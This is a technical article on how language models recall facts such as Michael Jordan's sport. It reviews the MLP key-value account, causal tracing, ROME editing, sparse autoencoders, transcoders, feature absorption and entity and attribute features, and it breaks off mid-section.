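# Sparse features and attribution graphs in the study of factual recall

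## How a language model recalls a fact, and the MLP account of it

In factual recall, a language model completes a statement about the world using what it learned in training, not information in the prompt. A common test case is the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model with a few billion parameters can complete with "basketball". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, like such prompts because the right answer is short and has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups developed an influential explanation in which one kind of layer, the MLP, stores and retrieves facts. Researchers can now test this explanation more closely with sparse dictionaries, newer tools that split a model's internal activity into many separate parts.

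### From "Jordan" to "basketball"

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", if "Michael" and "Jordan" are one token each, neither identifies the basketball player, since many people are named Michael and Jordan is also a country. The model has to combine the two, and it can do so no earlier than "Jordan", because the computation at each position can use only that token and the ones before it. For the same reason, the computation at "Jordan" cannot use the later words "plays the sport of" to single out the player's sport. The model predicts the next word from the last position, "of", so information about the player has to reach that position and be combined there with the information that a sport is needed.

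Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one long vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. For the token at position $i$, layer $\ell$ makes the update

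$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer"). Attention consists of heads that work in parallel, and each head copies information from the residual stream of earlier tokens to that of a later one. Nothing else in the network moves information between positions.

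An MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce hidden units, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. It then applies a nonlinear function to them and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. A neuron is one of these hidden units, measured just after the nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "basketball" should have the highest probability.

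### The four claims

The MLP account describes what happens along this route. An attribute is a property of an entity that one can ask the model for, such as a player's sport or a city's country. The subject tokens are the tokens of the entity itself, here "Michael" and "Jordan". In these terms the account makes four claims:

1. Enrichment: MLP layers at the last subject token add attributes of the entity to the residual stream.
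2. Key-value neurons: each neuron pairs a key, which detects a pattern in the input, with a value, which the layer writes out when the key matches.
3. Storage: the facts reside in the weights of those MLP layers.
4. Extraction: attention carries the requested attribute from the subject to the last token.

The claims come from different papers, and one can fail while the others stand.

The idea of key-value neurons is the oldest. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP layer has almost the same form as an earlier device called a neural memory. Leaving out constant terms,

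$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $v_i$ holds its output weights, and $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches the key, and so fixes how much of the value the layer adds. To find out whether keys match anything a person would recognise, the team sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron they retrieved the 25 stretches of text that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", for instance, and one in the last layer to text about television shows.

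This is still far from a table with one fact per row. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. Keys and values also matched only loosely. The team compared each value's top token with the token that actually followed the input that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, and agreed in up to 3.5% of neurons in higher layers, against 0.0004% by chance. The low agreement in the early layers may be partly an artefact, since their outputs may not translate directly into words. None of these results specifically concerned facts about named people or places, so the claim that neurons store facts, rather than just detect patterns, needed other evidence.

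Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found some evidence for the MLP account using a method they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements and recorded its internal activity. Then they added noise to the subject tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They repeated the noisy run while restoring one piece of the original activity at a time. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token, around layer 15, regained 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there regained only 1.6.

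The team went on to edit the weights. Their method, ROME, takes the neuron activations at the last subject token as a key $k_*$, searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict a new answer, and links the two by changing the second matrix $W$ of a single MLP layer:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the change disturbs other memories as little as possible, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and the layer's previous output. After an edit such as changing the Space Needle's location to Paris, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly all of 7,500 test cases, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before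 editing.

The key in ROME is a pattern across all the neurons of a layer, which Meng and colleagues note differs from the view of each neuron as its own memory. The claim that the layer stores facts could therefore be true even if single neurons do not act as key-value memories. A successful edit proves only that a layer can hold a fact, not that training put it there. Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that a fact can also be changed by editing weights outside the places that methods like ROME pick out.

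This mismatch prompted Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) to ask how facts get from the weights to the output. Their paper, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, is the main source for the enrichment and extraction claims. They translated the residual stream at the last subject token into vocabulary words and measured what share of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, both in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In GPT-2, the share fell by about 88% when the researchers cancelled the MLP outputs at that token in ten consecutive early layers, but by less than 30% when they cancelled attention outputs. Words from Wikipedia passages only roughly represent a subject's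 attributes, and the translation into words is least reliable in early layers. Still, a gap of that size is hard to explain if the MLP layers do little.

To study extraction, the same team blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers, which lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one layer's attention output had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for the MLP outputs. The right attribute rose from around 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation to first in the attention output, so attention did more than pass along a finished answer.

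In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights link the subject to the attribute. This counts against the strict form of the storage claim, since some of the knowledge is then in attention. The balance may also depend on the type of model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but reports that in models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, factual associations lie more in attention.

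The extraction claim has also needed amendment. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) analysed how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes prompts such as "plays the sport of". Some heads attend to the subject and extract the same attribute whatever the question, so they boost "basketball" even on a prompt for Michael Jordan's country. Others attend to the words "plays the sport of" and promote many sports, whoever the athlete is. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the last token also promote many sports. The right answer scores highest because these contributions add up on it. The broad route seems to recur in newer models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that in Google's Gemma 2 models, early heads merge a name into its last token and later heads move attributes from there to the end of the prompt.

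### Why single neurons are hard to read

None of these studies showed, neuron by neuron, how an MLP layer gets from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". One obstacle is that many neurons have no single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

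The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a tiny network that had to represent five properties of its input in two dimensions. When the properties were often present together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. As the properties became rarer, it represented more of them. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

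A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Concepts stored along these almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. Rare concepts are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the remaining noise. Facts about people seem to suit this scheme, since any one athlete appears in very little text and a model rarely has to handle two of them at the same token. This is only a plausibility argument, though, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

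If the direction for "plays basketball" runs across hundreds of neurons, and each of those neurons also helps represent many other concepts, then the texts that activate any one neuron will reveal little about the fact. Researchers therefore tried sparse dictionaries, which learn a large set of directions, called features, only a few of which are active on any token. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) disputes that neurons are much harder to interpret than such features.

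### What would confirm, refine or overturn each claim

A researcher who has identified a model's features can check which ones are active at "Jordan", which layer wrote them, what they feed into, and whether the model still predicts "basketball" when they are switched off. The last check gives the strongest evidence, because a feature that is active on basketball players may be a by-product that no later layer uses. Activity without an intervention is therefore weak support for any of the claims.

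| Claim | Confirmed if | Refined if | Overturned if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | MLP layers at the last subject token write features for the attributes, and removing these features removes the answer | MLP layers there write mainly the entity's identity or category, and later steps derive the attribute | The answer survives without any MLP contribution at the subject tokens |
| Key-value neurons | Single neurons with a readable trigger and a matching output account for the recall | The key-value form holds for learned features, which are spread over many neurons | The lookup works only through dense combinations, with no readable trigger and output in any basis |
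| Storage | The link from entity to attribute depends on MLP weights alone | MLP and attention weights share the link, in proportions that vary with the fact or the model | Attention weights hold the link, and MLP layers only prepare the input |
| Extraction | Attention heads pick out the requested attribute at the subject and carry it to the last token | Heads carry several attributes, and the right one wins by adding up with other contributions | Heads carry only the entity's identity, and layers at the last token work out the attribute |

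A claim can also remain untested because dictionaries reproduce only part of a model's activity and may miss the step in question. If no set of features explains how "Michael Jordan" leads to "basketball", the lookup may still take place in the MLP layers, in a form that nobody can yet interpret unit by unit. That would weaken the key-value claim but leave the storage claim unaffected.

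## Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of a finished language model. It takes one activation vector, such as the residual stream at "Jordan" halfway through the model, and rebuilds it from a few features. A transcoder has the same structure, but it learns to approximate an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Most feature-level evidence on factual recall comes from these two tools.

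### Encoding and decoding an activation

An SAE first runs an encoder, which turns the activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ with one number per feature:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ belongs to one feature. The SAE takes the dot product of this row with $x$, adds the feature's bias and applies ReLU. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that remain active:

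$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The reconstruction loss, on the left, is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity penalty, on the right, is the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The SAE is trained without labels for concepts. Researchers hope that an SAE that must describe each vector with few directions will learn directions that match concepts the model uses.

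Suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions, the activation at "Jordan" is $x = (2,\ 1,\ 0.2)$, and the SAE has four features with the illustrative labels below. Each feature has the same direction in the encoder and decoder, every encoder bias is −0.1, and the decoder bias is zero.

| Feature | Direction $d$ | $x \cdot d$ | Activation after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.9 |
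| American | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 |
| city | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.04 | 0 |
| chemistry | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.44 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the reconstruction is $1.9\,(1,0,0) + 0.9\,(0,1,0) = (1.9,\ 0.9,\ 0)$. That leaves an error of $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.2)$, whose squared length is 0.06, or about 1% of the squared length of $x$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the penalty is $0.2 \times 2.8 = 0.56$ and the total loss is 0.62.

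The 0.2 in the third dimension is left over because neither active feature points that way. The other two errors come from the penalty, which shrinks the activations. Activations of 2 and 1 would reproduce the first two dimensions exactly, but the loss would be slightly higher, at $0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with a rule called TopK. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Another common rule, JumpReLU, leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

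An SAE could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every activation tiny and every decoder direction correspondingly long. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevented this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of the feature's decoder direction. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

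Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. They also measured how much the SAE's reconstruction error matters by replacing GPT-4's residual stream activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage to GPT-4's predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting the residual stream to zero is so destructive.

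### From what a layer holds to what it computes

An SAE trained on the residual stream may reveal that a basketball feature is active at "Jordan". This shows that the model represents the attribute at that point, but not which layer wrote it or what in the input caused the layer to write it. Training one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output gives only a partial answer, because the input features affect the output features through the layer's neurons.

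*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that an SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of an input feature on an output feature varies from prompt to prompt. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP, but it would not show whether English surnames also activate that later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature sometimes fails to activate it.

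Their solution was to replace the MLP with a transcoder. The idea had already appeared in print, but Dunefsky and colleagues, along with Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, turned it into a method for tracing circuits, the chains of parts inside a model that produce a particular behaviour. A transcoder reads the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

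$$\hat{m} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{m}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A transcoder differs from an SAE only in what it reconstructs. A transcoder feature at "Jordan" therefore has an encoder direction that determines which input activates it, perhaps the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan", and a decoder direction that determines what it adds to the residual stream, perhaps something that favours "basketball". Both directions are fixed weights, so the direct connection from one feature to another at the same token is the same on every prompt. This makes it possible to draw graphs of features.

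A transcoder has much the same form as the MLP it replaces. Ge and colleagues argue that the important difference is sparsity, which makes the hidden units readable. A transcoder is also much wider than the MLP. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that take 4,096-dimensional inputs and have 131,072 features, of which 128 are active at a time.

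Without the biases, the transcoder formula is the key-value sum that Geva, Schuster and colleagues described for neurons, with encoder directions as keys and decoder directions as values. Researchers can therefore use transcoders to test whether the key-value claim about MLPs holds for learned features when it fails for single neurons. But every transcoder has keys and values by construction, whatever the MLP does, so support for the claim has to come from how closely a few active features reproduce the MLP's output and whether their triggers and effects make sense.

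In an early test, Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 random features of an SAE trained on the same layer's input, in the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia. They looked at the texts that most activated each feature, without knowing whether the feature came from the transcoder or the SAE, and found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The sample is small and the method's developers were the judges, but the transcoder features seemed no harder to interpret than the SAE features.

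Some transcoders add a direct linear path, $W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$, from the MLP's input to the predicted output. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses these skip transcoders because MLP layers seem to behave partly like a simple linear map, and the features can then represent the rest. The drawback for research on recall is that any part of a fact that passes through the linear path has no feature attached to it.

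### Features that write to many layers

If several MLP layers in a row strengthen the same concept, separate transcoders will learn a separate feature for it in each layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found this on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can merge such a series into one feature. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

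$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}) \qquad \hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream that the features of layer $\ell$ read. The predicted MLP output $\hat{m}^{\ell}$ adds up contributions from the features of layer $\ell$ and every earlier layer, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix. Training fits all layers together, with a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

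$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{m}^{\ell} - m^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, z_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The norm in the penalty covers all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ taken together, and $c$ is a second constant that the researcher sets. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a strongly active feature is hardly larger than for a moderately active one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features than a plain sum does.

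CLTs take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues trained theirs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on an 18-layer model with 17 MLP layers. For the smaller model, a CLT needs 153 decoder matrices, while separate transcoders would need 17. However, the CLT reduced the Copenhagen path to features in layer 1.

This simplification makes the MLP account harder to test. The account's claims about enrichment and storage concern which layers are responsible, but a CLT can attribute part of a late layer's output to a feature that reads at layer 1. In the same example, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT graph did not show this mutual reinforcement. If the original model works that way, the CLT graph makes its recall look simpler than it is.

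### How a feature gets its name, and how to test it

Training produces numbered features without labels. To label one, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages where the feature is most active. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named it after the bridge. They then used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score about 1,000 examples of the feature's activity, and it rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the label.

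Weaker activations match a feature's label less closely. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activity has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the name gives a false sense of security. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "the word stop" still scored highly on an automated test.

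A second clue is which output tokens a feature promotes. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores gives a list of tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Ameisen and colleagues find this list most informative in late layers, where many features simply make a particular word more likely. In early layers, many features respond to particular words in the prompt. Features in the middle layers are harder to label, so the researchers also look at which other features they connect to.

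Researchers can also calculate, without collecting any passages, which tokens would activate a feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction by the model's vector for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

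Even a carefully chosen feature label can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found an addition feature whose example texts suggested "the sum ends in 5". When they tested it on all pairs of two-digit numbers, it turned out to respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A "basketball" feature at "Jordan" is also hard to label because it could represent the sport, the NBA, famous athletes or the player himself, which all tend to occur in the same texts. Researchers can't test a label for a factual feature on every possible case, as they can with two-digit addition.

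Steering tests a label by changing the feature while the model runs. The usual formula is

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

where $h$ is the model's activation, $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, with negative values suppressing the feature. To switch off "basketball" in the toy example, one would subtract $1.9\,(1,0,0)$ from the original $x$, giving $(0.1,\ 1,\ 0.2)$. Subtracting from $x$ and not from the reconstruction leaves the SAE's error in place, so any change in the output comes from the feature alone. If the label is right and the model uses the feature, "basketball" should become less likely as the next word, while facts about Jordan's nationality should survive.

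*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a Qwen3 model that switched to Chinese while replying to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, after which the reply stayed in English. Such a result shows that the direction affects the output as expected, but the feature may also do things its label doesn't cover. A large $\alpha$ can also push the model into states that it never reaches on its own.

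### When the "city" feature skips Paris

A larger dictionary often uses several features for a concept that a smaller one represents with a single feature, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting can go much further. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

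Researchers can find and group the pieces of a split feature, but absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named, is harder to spot. It arises when one concept implies another, as "Paris" implies "city". Suppose the model represents "city" and "Paris" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, $c$ and $p$, and the activation at the word "Paris" is $c + p$. An SAE could use two features with an activation of 1 each, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. Or it could learn a single "Paris" feature that points along $c + p$, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and keep the "city" feature off. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "city" feature that is active on cities except those with a feature of their own. Ameisen and colleagues give a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles" as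 an example.

Chanin and colleagues produced the effect in a small experiment with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE's unit for the first did not activate when the second was present, and the unit for the second represented both features' directions.

They then looked for it in Gemma 2 2B by prompting the model to name the first letter of a word. One SAE feature was active on most words starting with "s", but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature contained about a fifth as much of the starts-with-S direction as the main feature, but was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of that direction. Switching it off affected the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature, but had little effect once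 the researchers had removed the starts-with-S part of its direction.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, hundreds in all, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates it, since it counts only cases where a single feature takes over completely. The tests covered spelling, not facts, so the rate for cities or athletes could be different. There is still reason to expect absorption with facts, because it is caused by the pressure for sparsity, which transcoders share, and because entities always imply many attributes.

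A researcher who finds the "city" feature inactive at "Paris" could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent Paris as a city there. Suppressing that feature would change nothing because its activation is already zero, while suppressing the "Paris" feature would remove the city and its attributes together. If MLP layers appear to write only an entity's identity, the result is therefore ambiguous evidence about the enrichment claim, since the attributes may be missing or may be contained in the entity feature. Chanin and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "Physicist" and "starts with E".

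A smaller dictionary reduces splitting but captures less of the model's computation. Matryoshka training instead builds nested dictionaries, in which the first features have to reconstruct the activation without the later, more specific ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, this technique helps the company's newer SAEs find more useful concepts and reduces their flaws.

### Open dictionaries in 2026

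Training a dictionary for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers start from published ones. The broadest set is McDougall and colleagues' Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. Its single-layer SAEs have from about 16,000 to a million features. Qwen-Scope followed in 2026 with SAEs for seven models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses separate Qwen 3 transcoders with 163,840 features each. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which argues that many transcoder features are really just individual neurons, uses these transcoders and several sets for Gemma and Llama models.

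| Language models | Openly available dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SAEs, CLT |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | SAEs and transcoders for every layer; CLTs for the 270M and 1B models |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs, transcoders |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B to 14B | Transcoders for the 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B models; SAEs for the 1.7B and 8B models |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | SAEs |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B to 35B-A3B | SAEs |

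Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demo lets anyone explore features of Gemma 3 27B in a web browser. By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, as it acknowledged in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The CLTs in the table cover models with at most about 2 billion parameters, while Anthropic owns the CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

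## Entity, category and attribute features at the subject

A name can activate many features at once, and they describe the entity in different ways. Templeton and colleagues listed the five features most active on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", using their SAE with 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The strongest was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The other four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

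Sorting such features into four kinds helps in studying factual recall. An entity feature responds to one person, place or thing, while a category feature responds to a class such as landmarks or athletes. A surface-form feature responds to particular words, whatever they refer to. An attribute feature represents a property that the text doesn't have to mention, such as the state where an athlete played. The enrichment claim depends mainly on attribute features.

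### Examples of each kind

All the features in this table come from Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Kind | Feature | What activates it | Features in the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Rosalind Franklin | Her name and accounts of her work | 4 million |
| Entity | Rwanda | The country's name and descriptions of it | 34 million |
| Category | Tourist attractions | The Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel, the Golden Gate Bridge | 1 million |
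| Attribute of Kobe Bryant | Los Angeles Lakers | Text about the basketball team | 1 million |
| Attribute of Kobe Bryant | California | Text about the state, mostly after the word "California" | 1 million |
| Surface form | "bridge" | The word in several languages | 34 million |

Entity features do not depend on one spelling of a name. When the team gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, the bridge's feature had the highest average activation for each language. Although the team had trained the SAE only on text, this was also the top feature for a photograph of the bridge, after they excluded features that respond to images in general.

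The "bridge" feature is somewhat abstract, since a Russian word for bridge also activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a layer 8 feature in Gemma 2 2B that is tied more closely to surface form and responds to "primary" in its various spellings.

The best evidence for attribute features in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which names neither the team nor the state. Templeton and colleagues set the active features to zero one at a time and measured how far the score for "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany", the model's most likely alternative. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers features again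 had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The effect of an attribute feature therefore depended on whether the attribute was relevant to the question.

The team calls this example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mostly represented the input or the output, with no intermediate step. Even on the Bryant prompt, the important features were hard to identify by activity. The Lakers feature ranked 70th in activity across the prompt and the California feature 97th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. A list of the most active features on a name, like the one for "Bridge", can therefore omit the attributes that matter for the answer.

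The example also shows that which of the four kinds a feature belongs to can change with context. The California feature is an entity feature in a text about California and an attribute feature in a question about Kobe Bryant. Similarly, "landmark" is a category, but it is also an attribute of the Golden Gate Bridge that a question could ask for. Other features on a name fit none of the four kinds, including some that indicate whether the model can recall facts about the entity.

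### Which entities get a feature of their own

A dictionary has a limited number of features, and a feature for a rare entity reduces the training loss only on the few tokens where that entity appears. Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be before an SAE learns a feature for it. They chose between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt for each concept, and collected the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

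Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones did not, with about the same threshold in all four groups. If $N$ is the number of features in the SAE that are not dead, the frequency $f_{50}$ at which a concept has an even chance of its own feature is roughly

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

The measured thresholds were slightly lower than this. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so an entity needed to appear about once in 12 million tokens. For the SAE with 1 million features, nearly all of them live, the threshold was about once in a million. An entity that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. The SAEs' training data closely resembled the model's, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a concept's frequency in one from the effect of its frequency in the other.

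If the rule carries over to open models, many published dictionaries are too small to have separate features for most athletes. A dictionary with 16,000 features would have separate features only for things that appear about once in 16,000 tokens or more often. This extrapolates from three SAEs on a single layer of one model, but it is a reason to expect broader features in small dictionaries.

A model can know about an entity even if the SAE has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. The reconstruction can still identify an entity without its own feature through a combination of broader features. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. A little-known basketball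 player might similarly appear as a combination of features for his sport, his nationality and the words in his name. We cannot tell from the SAE's features alone whether the model itself represents him this way or has a direction for him that the SAE missed.

Dictionary size affects which kinds of feature a researcher finds on the same token. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two features in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Small dictionaries will tend to show categories and attributes, while large ones will show more individual entities, whose features may also absorb the attributes. Changing the dictionary can thus make the same model's MLP layers appear to write identities instead of attributes.

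The directions of entity features may also contain information that the entities share. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were further still. If nearby directions overlap because the places have attributes in common, then the bridge's direction contains part of "San Francisco", much as in absorption.

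### From input features to output features

The tokens that activate a feature can be a poor guide to its effect on the output, so Arad and colleagues measured the two separately. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. A feature that responds to "primary" and also promotes it has a high input score.

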